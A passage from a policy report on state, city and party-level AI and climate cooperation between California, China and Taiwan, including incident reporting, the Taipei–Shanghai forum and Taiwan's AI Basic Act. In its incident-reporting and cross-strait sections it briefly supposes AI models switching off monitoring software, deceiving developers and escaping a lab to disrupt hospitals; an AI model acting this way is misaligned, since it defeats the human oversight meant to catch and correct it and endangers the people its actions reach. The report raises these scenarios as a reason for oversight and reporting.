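The *Memorandum of Understanding on Enhancing Cooperation* (2023) between the State of California and China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) continued a partnership from 2015. The two sides planned to exchange information, meet annually and do joint research, and they named a Chinese energy institute and a climate institute at the University of California, Berkeley, as contact points. The memorandum commits no money and creates no "legally binding rights or obligations", and either side can leave at any time. Unlike the carbon market,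 it did not depend on the two sides having matching rules at home. They are due to review it in October 2027, when California will have a new governor.

Some meetings followed, including a May 2024 event in Berkeley on climate action by states, provinces and cities, which officials from both countries attended. But there is no public evidence that any of the five memoranda led to a binding rule in China.

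Newsom's office claims an earlier success, saying that Shanghai officials saw ships plugged into shore power at Long Beach in 2005 and that Shanghai's port became "100% electric" a few years later. The timing is consistent with California's influence, but the office has an interest in claiming credit, and it is unclear what "100% electric" covers. Shanghai also had its own reason to act because its air was polluted.

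Electric cars are a better example. California adopted a rule in 1990 that pushed carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, and it later let companies that fell short buy credits from those that sold more. Chinese ministries adopted a similar credit system in 2017, which researchers generally regard as an adaptation of California's. Academics at the University of California, Davis, had been working with a Chinese state-owned automotive institute since 2014. China already wanted a large electric car industry and might have used other means to get one, so California probably influenced the form of the rule more than the decision to have it. Even so, a national government adopted part of a state's policy (level 5) after California had tried that policy for decades.

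Contacts of this kind draw political criticism. About 60 advocacy groups accused Newsom of turning away from human rights during the 2023 trip, and he replied that "we can do many things at once", according to The Diplomat (2023). A governor who went to China to discuss AI would find human rights harder to avoid, because Chinese authorities use AI for surveillance.

### No known counterpart for AI safety

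There is no public record of an American state or city and a Chinese authority addressing AI safety through a memorandum, a sister-city project or a governor's visit, so there is nothing to place on the scale, even at level 1. Officials may have raised AI in private, but Legal Planet's *Gov. Newsom Goes to China to Talk Climate* (2023) described Newsom's 2023 trip beforehand as "entirely focused on climate talks", and the NDRC memorandum does not mention AI.

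By December 2025 California had passed 42 laws regulating AI in ten years, more than any other state, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. It also still makes agreements abroad, but it has kept these largely separate from its work on AI. At New York's Climate Week in September 2026, Governor Newsom announced a memorandum with Spain (Governor of California's *As Trump undermines America’s alliances and energy security* (2026)). Within a day or so he also named four experts to advise on an AI order he had just issued. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes proposals to place independent checkers inside frontier AI companies and to require a "kill switch" for their models. These rules would apply to companies within California's reach.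 Newsom's later agreements, with Poland in November and Mexico in December, were about climate.

The difference makes some sense. Most of the emissions that warm California come from elsewhere, so it needs partners, whereas it can regulate several of the leading AI developers by itself. But it can't regulate Chinese laboratories, whose models could also harm Californians. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has been Shanghai's sister city for more than 45 years. This gives two important AI centres a formal link, but it isn't known to have been used for work on AI safety.

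### What Shenzhen and Shanghai can put into law

Larger Chinese cities have something to offer a partner like California because their people's congresses can pass regulations, provided these do not contradict national law. Shanghai has the powers of a province, and Shenzhen, as a special economic zone, can adapt some national rules to local conditions. Only the national legislature can make criminal law and legislate on certain other matters, and its Standing Committee can annul local regulations.

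Shanghai and Shenzhen both adopted AI regulations in 2022, which took effect on 1 October and 1 November respectively. The regulations mainly aimed to promote the industry by supporting computing power, data and research, but they also sorted AI by risk. Shenzhen called for assessment in advance and risk warnings for high-risk uses. Shanghai planned to keep a list of high-risk products and services and review whether they were necessary, legitimate and controllable. For lower risks, both cities preferred disclosure beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

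These are binding local laws (level 3), though their safety provisions leave much for officials to decide later. Unlike California, neither city set a computing threshold for frontier models or required developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks. Many leading Chinese developers are based elsewhere, including DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Moonshot AI in Beijing.

The two regulations probably did not shape China's national rules. The national measures on generative AI of August 2023 called for supervision by category and level of risk, which resembles the cities' approach. But national rules on recommendation algorithms had already used this idea in March 2022, before either city acted. The phrase was common in Chinese regulation by 2023, so its use in the generative AI measures is weak evidence of borrowing. A general AI law would have been a more natural place for the cities' ideas. China's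 cabinet included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

Local experiments in China sometimes become national policy. Shenzhen opened the country's first pilot carbon market in 2013, other places followed, and national trading began in 2021. If a Chinese city tried a reporting system for AI incidents, the central government might later adopt it. That possibility is probably the best reason for an American state to work with a Chinese city, though the central government has often acted first on AI.

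### Why local ties have narrowed

The federal government has ended much of its support for these contacts. In October 2020 the State Department withdrew from a forum for American governors and Chinese provincial leaders. Two years later it opened a unit to help cities and states with diplomacy, but the Trump administration closed it in 2025. American counterintelligence officials had meanwhile warned state and local leaders that Beijing might use friendly contacts to influence them.

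Several states have added restrictions of their own. Texas banned the Chinese AI application DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. These bans protect official data and don't prevent talks with Chinese officials, but a governor who has called Chinese AI a spying risk would find it awkward to sign an AI memorandum with a Chinese province. That year Texas also outlawed sister-city agreements with places in countries it considers adversaries, including China. Houston had been Shenzhen's sister city since 1986.

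California can still cooperate with China without federal help. Newsom signed his five memoranda three years after the governors' forum ended, and a state does not need a federal office to arrange a visit. Losing that help would matter more for a smaller state or a city with no experience of China.

China's central control is a bigger obstacle. Under a 2023 law on foreign relations, provinces and cities conduct exchanges abroad within limits set by the central authorities. An American partner could therefore take an AI agreement with Shanghai as a sign that Beijing approved, and the agreement might carry more weight than one with a city that acted independently. But Beijing could also stop the work whenever relations worsened, which is when a local channel would be most useful.

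The 2023 trip doesn't show that local ties can withstand such a crisis, because relations between the two governments were improving at the time. Xi himself received Newsom, three weeks before flying to California to meet Biden. Quebec is a very different partner because it makes its own environmental law and didn't need Washington or a hostile national government to approve its carbon market.

### Sharing report forms but not permits

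Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of AI safety to coordinate the way California and Quebec coordinated on carbon. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases to provincial internet regulators within four hours. A US state and a Chinese province could agree on a short list of questions, such as when an incident happened, whether the model was in internal use, what the model did and how much harm resulted. Each would add those questions to its own reporting form under its own law.

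A Chinese province could publish anonymous totals in the same categories as California's, and neither side would have to share any company's confidential report with the other. Officials could then see, for example, whether models in both countries had begun to switch off monitoring software. A university institute could maintain the reporting form, much as a non-profit company keeps the carbon market's permit records without making policy.

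The partners would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. The Chinese rules cover network attacks and failures, so a model that deceived its developers without damaging anything might not count. In California, a hacked server would count only if it met the law's much narrower test for a critical safety incident. The partners could start with the types of incident on which both already collect reports and add a category for loss of control. Agreed definitions might also help the federal incident channel.

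Annual totals would come too late to warn anyone of an emergency, and neither side could easily tell whether the other was leaving out embarrassing cases. Carbon regulators have an easier task, because they can compare a company's reported emissions with the fuel it burned.

An AI agreement could not copy the trade in permits between California and Quebec. In a hypothetical case, cutting a ton of emissions costs $60 in Quebec and $30 in California. If a Quebec company buys a California permit for $45, it saves $15, and the California company that cut the extra ton earns $15. The climate is no worse off, because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. AI risks do not offset each other in this way, since testing one model twice in San Francisco does not reduce the risk from an untested model in Shanghai.

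The nearest AI equivalent would be for California and Chinese authorities to accept each other's safety tests, so that a model that had passed in Shanghai could skip a test in California. But California's frontier AI law sets no official test that a foreign one could replace. Mutual acceptance would also require inspectors from each side to trust the other's laboratories, and a false pass could do far more harm than a false emissions permit. Security restrictions would make such inspections very difficult for a state to arrange.

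An AI arrangement without trade would also lack the financial incentives that helped keep the carbon market together. Companies wanted cheaper permits and California wanted auction revenue. A shared form would give officials some useful statistics but create more paperwork for companies. The arrangement would depend on the interest of a few people in office, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

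California could begin without a Chinese partner by publishing its incident categories in English and Chinese, along with the first totals. Any regulator in China could then copy the categories without signing an agreement. China adapted California's electric car rule after seeing it work for years, but California does not yet have comparable results from its AI law.

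## Contacts across the Taiwan Strait

The city governments of Taipei and Shanghai meet every year and have discussed AI at these meetings. No pair of American and Chinese cities is known to do the same. The meetings have continued even though official talks between Taipei and Beijing stopped in 2016, a far longer break than the one between Washington and Beijing. Political parties on the two sides also stay in touch, and Taiwanese legislators have joined an international network concerned with China. None of these contacts is known to have produced an AI safety measure.

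### Taiwan's status and the suspended channel

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan, while the Communist Party founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland. The People's Republic considers Taiwan part of its territory and has not ruled out using force to take it. But it has never governed the island, which has its own armed forces, currency and elected government. Most countries have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

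Taiwan's parties disagree about the island's status too. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, regards Taiwan as already sovereign and not subordinate to Beijing. The Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, opposes independence and wants closer ties with the mainland.

Neither government recognises the other, so they negotiated through two nominally private bodies founded in 1991, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and China's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits. Between 2008 and 2015, under a KMT president, these bodies signed more than 20 agreements on matters such as flights, food safety and crime. A 2011 agreement on the safety of nuclear power stations provides for each side to notify the other of accidents. A cross-strait channel for reporting AI incidents could follow the same pattern.

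Beijing suspended the channel in 2016, after the new DPP president, Tsai Ing-wen, declined to endorse the "1992 consensus", an understanding that both sides belong to one China. The KMT maintains that each side may define "China" in its own way. Official communication was still "largely suspended" in December 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taipei mayor calls for 'peace and prosperity' at Shanghai forum* (2025).

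Suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and began to disrupt Taiwanese hospitals. The Straits Exchange Foundation could send a message to its counterpart but could not count on an answer. Taipei city officials could telephone people they know in Shanghai, but those people have no authority over the laboratory. Taiwan might hear more from Washington if China had used its new incident channel with the United States.

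### The Taipei–Shanghai forum

Taipei and Shanghai have held their Twin-City Forum every year since 2010, taking turns as host. The Taipei Times (2025) calls it the only platform for direct exchanges between officials from the two sides. But in September 2026 Liang Wen-chieh, spokesman for Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, called it a local exchange like those between Nantou and Hangzhou or Miaoli and Hubei, according to Newtalk's *「雙城論壇」年底是否在台舉辦？* (2026). The council is part of a DPP government, while Taipei's mayor, Chiang Wan-an, belongs to the KMT, so each has a political reason to describe the forum as it does.

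The original programme for the 2025 forum, planned for late September, concentrated on AI in city administration and urban development, according to TVBS News' *Mayor Chiang to lead delegation to Shanghai city forum* (2025). Three days before the opening, Taipei postponed the trip, citing "unresolved details". Several central government agencies had not yet approved one of the two planned memoranda, and the cities were still negotiating the other. A KMT city councillor accused the Mainland Affairs Council of obstruction. Liang replied that the government had agreed to the trip the previous Friday and that the postponement had surprised him.

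The forum finally met in Shanghai on 28 December 2025. In *2025 Shanghai-Taipei City Forum Highlights Tech-Driven Cooperation, Deepens Cross-Strait Ties*, Yang (2025) reports that Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, wanted the cities to share their experience of using AI in urban management, public security and social welfare. Specialists discussed health care, rail transport and ageing in separate sessions. The cities signed memoranda on water treatment and vocational training, bringing the total since 2010 to 49.

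All of this concerned how cities can use AI. The published accounts do not cover testing models, reporting accidents or keeping powerful systems under human control, and none of the 47 earlier memoranda is known to cover these subjects either.

It was Taipei's turn to host the forum in 2026, and the city scheduled it for after the local elections in late November, which Chiang won. Chiu Chui-cheng, the head of the Mainland Affairs Council, told Newtalk that by 1 December the council had received Taipei's application but not a complete list of the Shanghai delegation. The city hoped to hold the forum in the second half of December.

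| | 2025 forum | 2026 forum (as planned on 1 December) |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Shanghai, 28 December, after a postponement from September | Taipei, mid- to late December, awaiting central approval |
| Main subjects | Technology in daily life, including AI in city services | Extreme weather, water management, urban sustainability |
| Memoranda | Water treatment; vocational training | Fashion industry; traffic management |
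| AI safety provisions | None reported | None reported |

The forum can still spread a practice from one city to the other. In his 2025 speech, Chiang said it had helped Shanghai develop its telephone hotline for residents, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The claim is plausible, because one city can watch another run a hotline and then copy it, though Chiang has an interest in showing that the forum works and Shanghai might have set up a hotline anyway. An AI safety practice could spread in the same way if either city had one to show.

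### What a Taiwanese city may sign

Taiwan's main law on dealings with the mainland, usually called the Cross-Strait Act, keeps local diplomacy under central control. Under Article 5-1, no local government may negotiate and sign an agreement of any kind with a mainland person or organisation unless the Mainland Affairs Council authorises it. Under a separate article, a local government needs the cabinet's approval to form an alliance with a mainland one.

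If Taipei and Shanghai wanted to warn each other about failures of AI systems in hospitals or on the underground, Taipei would have to send a draft agreement to the central government. The council would consult the ministries responsible for health, transport and digital affairs, and any of them could object. If one did, Taipei would have to discuss the text with Shanghai again. Taipei's deputy mayor, Lin Yi-hua, said in 2025 that the city would have to do this if a central agency disagreed with any part of the memoranda.

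California signed its memorandum with China's national economic planner without needing this kind of approval from Washington. The Taiwanese rule makes an unauthorised agreement much less likely, but it also means a city can't use the forum to get around a dispute between the two governments, because either one can stop an agreement.

Taiwan's central government also decides which mainland officials may enter. It refused entry to the head of a Shanghai delegation coming to Taipei for the first public appearance of two red pandas in July 2026. In September it admitted only part of a team preparing the forum, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *上海“雙城論壇”踩線團赴台遭刁難* (2026). Newtalk identified one of those reportedly kept out as Li Xiaodong, deputy head of Shanghai's Taiwan Affairs Office. His office helps carry out Beijing's policy on Taiwan, so excluding him would be less arbitrary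 than excluding a technical specialist such as a water engineer.

### Contacts between the Kuomintang and the Communist Party

The KMT and the Communist Party can talk when the two governments do not, because Beijing accepts the KMT's position on "one China" as a basis for dialogue. KMT politicians visit the mainland often. Within days of winning office in the November 2026 elections, Chen Yu-jen went to Beijing to meet Song Tao, head of China's Taiwan Affairs Office.

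The KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, presents her party as a "bridge builder" (Focus Taiwan, *KMT to serve as bridge for cross-strait peace*, 2026). On a visit to Boston that summer, she said that dialogue must rest on opposition to Taiwanese independence (Lin and Madjar, *KMT chair meets with US think tank leader*, 2026). Later in June, she named the principle that both sides belong to "one China" as the basis for restarting talks (Focus Taiwan, *Returning to 'one China' status quo key to restarting talks*, 2026). The DPP government rejects this condition, so the KMT could fully serve as a bridge only if the government changed its policy or lost power.

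No proposal on AI safety is known to have come from these party contacts in 2025 or 2026. When other cross-strait meetings have discussed AI, they have mostly focused on business. At a cross-strait session of Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, Taiwanese executives hoped to combine their island's electronics supply chain with China's market, according to CNA's *AI大會兩岸論壇 業界盼深化AI產業交流* (2026). That session brought together companies and academics and was not a party channel.

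The parties could not easily turn a proposal into an agreement. Article 5-1 also forbids private organisations from signing agreements with the mainland that involve government powers or political questions, unless the authorities approve. An alert system for AI accidents would almost certainly need government agencies to run it.

But the KMT can also act through Taiwan's legislature, where it and a smaller opposition party have had a majority since 2024 and can pass laws over the DPP's objections. An idea that KMT politicians brought home from Beijing could in principle become law in Taiwan without any cross-strait agreement, so Taiwan's AI law is worth checking for signs of such influence.

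### Practical contact or political influence

Supporters of the forum mainly argue that meeting is better than not meeting. In Shanghai in 2025, Chiang said that dialogue was better than confrontation and that meeting face to face at a tense time was a kind of strength. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a KMT councillor said that past forums had not touched on sensitive political questions.

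Gong and Chiang both talked about sovereignty in their speeches at the 2025 forum, even though the memoranda were about water and training. Gong told his visitors that people on both sides shared a bloodline and should work for the "great revival of the Chinese nation", a phrase Beijing uses for its national goals, including unification. Chiang answered by dating an event by the Republic of China calendar and praising democracy.

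It is hard to tell whether the forum lowers tension. China began large military exercises around Taiwan on 29 December 2025, the day after the mayors met, but nobody expects a meeting about city services to prevent such exercises. A fairer test would be whether officials who know each other handle small disputes better, and there seems to be no public evidence on that.

Critics worry about what is shared in these exchanges. Puma Shen, the DPP legislator who lost to Chiang in November, objected to giving China traffic data, asking "are you crazy?", according to 周 and 高 (2026), in *沈伯洋專訪6-5》談雙城論壇*. During the campaign he told SETN, a Taiwanese broadcaster, that he would keep the forum but limit data exchanges and refuse political preconditions. After the election he said that AI, medicine and disaster prevention were unsuitable subjects for exchange with the mainland, but the city's plan for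 December included disaster-related topics and a memorandum on traffic.

Shen's concern is reasonable for some kinds of information. A live feed from Taipei's traffic cameras could help an army plan its movements. A short account of how a city chatbot gave residents wrong advice, and how staff noticed, would reveal very little. Excluding AI altogether would block harmless exchanges as well as dangerous ones, but separating them would require officials to check each document, and the central government may not trust a KMT city hall to do that.

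Party politics also plays a part on both sides of the argument. Huang Kwei-bo, a Taiwanese academic quoted by the Hong Kong China News Agency, thinks the DPP wants to reduce the KMT's advantage in dealing with China. Zhu Songling, a mainland academic, considers cross-strait exchanges a very important political asset for KMT candidates, according to an analysis from another Hong Kong news agency that Global Times cites. After Chiang's victory, a Shanghai analyst claimed that Taipei had in effect voted for the forum. That overstates the result, because people also choose a mayor on housing, transport and other issues.

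### The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China

Taiwan's legislature cannot join the Inter-Parliamentary Union, but individual Taiwanese legislators belong to the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC). Legislators from several democracies founded IPAC in June 2020 to coordinate their approach to Beijing, and it now has members from more than 30 countries. Marco Rubio, now the US Secretary of State, was one of its first American co-chairs. Taiwan formally joined at IPAC's summit in Taipei in July 2024.

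Legislators from at least six countries, including Bolivia, Colombia and Slovakia, told the Associated Press that Chinese diplomats had sent them messages or asked for meetings to discourage them from attending that summit. Some called the pressure intimidating. Forty-nine legislators still attended. China's efforts suggest that it considered the summit important, though it objects to most foreign visits that give Taipei more recognition.

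IPAC is good at spreading a text among parliaments. In Taipei, its members agreed to promote a model resolution rejecting Beijing's view that the 1971 UN decision to give China's seat to the People's Republic had settled Taiwan's status. Australia's Senate passed a motion on the subject in August 2024, and the Dutch lower house passed one in September. The motions are not binding, but their timing and unusual subject make IPAC's influence clear. IPU members had no comparable success with their AI texts, probably because they did not agree on what to oppose.

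On technology, IPAC has concentrated on Chinese surveillance equipment, hacking and dependence on Chinese suppliers. Hackers working for the Chinese state targeted IPAC members' email accounts in 2021, according to an American indictment from March 2024. IPAC does not appear to have proposed rules for testing frontier models or reporting accidents.

One test of whether a rule is an AI safety norm or a security measure against China is whether it would apply equally to an American model. A duty to test models for help with biological weapons would pass, but Taiwan's decision in early 2025 to bar government agencies from using DeepSeek would not, because the government worried that data might reach Beijing. By this test, the links through the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC) have dealt with security concerns. These concerns are legitimate and sometimes overlap with safety. For example,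 a rule against AI systems that break into networks would protect Taiwan from both Chinese hackers and AI agents that escape human control. But an alliance organised around the threat from China is poorly placed to negotiate such a rule with China.

### What Taiwan's AI Basic Act requires

Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The Act, which has only 20 articles, tells the government to follow seven principles when it promotes AI: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. Under the security and safety principle, AI developers and users should have protections against threats and attacks so that systems stay robust and safe.

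The binding parts of Taiwan's AI Basic Act apply mainly to the state. According to *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026), all levels of government must assess the risks of the AI they use and adopt rules or internal controls for it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a scheme for classifying AI by risk that other agencies can use as a basis for their own rules. The ministry has since issued a first version, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a framework for regulators and a reference for industry.

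Li and Hsiung conclude in the legal guide *AI Watch* that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector. But the law firm Lee and Li points out that products classed as high-risk will have to carry clear warnings. Both statements can be true if the duty to warn begins only once a regulator has classified a product.

If Taipei's city government buys a chatbot to answer questions about welfare payments, the Act requires it to assess the risks and set rules for staff. The company that sells the chatbot has no duty unless a regulator decides that such software is high-risk, in which case the chatbot must carry a warning. A company that trained a model able to help hackers attack power stations would not have to test the model or tell anyone about it. The Act is therefore a binding rule (level 3), but it mostly binds government agencies and sets no computing threshold for frontier models.

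Yu and colleagues defend the focus on uses by arguing that a model poses a different risk when it summarises internal documents than when it decides on loans. This makes sense for errors and discrimination but less well for dangerous capabilities, which a model has before anyone chooses a use for it. Taiwan has a centre that evaluates AI systems, including language models' resistance to misuse. This resembles the pattern Schwab and colleagues found among middle powers, which tend to build the capacity to observe models without placing duties on the companies that make them.

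### Where the Act came from

The drafters looked mostly to democracies and international bodies. Yu and colleagues trace the seven principles to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the OECD's recommendation on AI, the EU's ethics guidelines and Singapore's governance framework. The Act's official text defines AI much as the government's 2024 draft did. K&L Gates (2024) found the draft's definition mostly in line with those used in the EU, the OECD and the United States.

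The KMT's legislators did not take Beijing as a model either when they proposed their own AI bill in March 2024. They cited the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved the week before (Taipei Times, 2024). If party contacts had shaped any Taiwanese text on AI, it would most likely have been this bill.

Late in the process, legislators added a special cabinet commission to coordinate AI policy. Its origin is less certain, but Yu and colleagues think similar laws in "neighboring countries" probably inspired it. They don't name the countries. South Korea and Japan are the most likely candidates, because both had recently passed general AI laws with high-level coordinating bodies, while China had no such law.

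The dates also rule out the 2025 city forum as an influence on the Act, since the mayors met in Shanghai five days after the legislature passed it. Legislators had introduced the first bill on the subject in 2019, and the government published its draft in July 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. Earlier forums could have had some effect, but nothing in the text points to one. Chinese and Taiwanese rules both sort AI by risk, but so do those of the EU and many others. The two sides differ openly on values. Taiwan's Act asks for respect for the rule of law and democratic values, while China's 2023 measures on generative AI require content to reflect "core socialist values".

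The Act gives the city forum a possible topic. It makes city and county governments the local authorities for AI, so Taipei now has to assess the systems it uses, and Shanghai's 2022 regulation provides for a list of high-risk AI products. The two cities could compare their assessment forms without exchanging residents' data. Taipei would need the Mainland Affairs Council's permission to put that in a memorandum, and the two memorandums it has submitted for December 2026 are about fashion and traffic.
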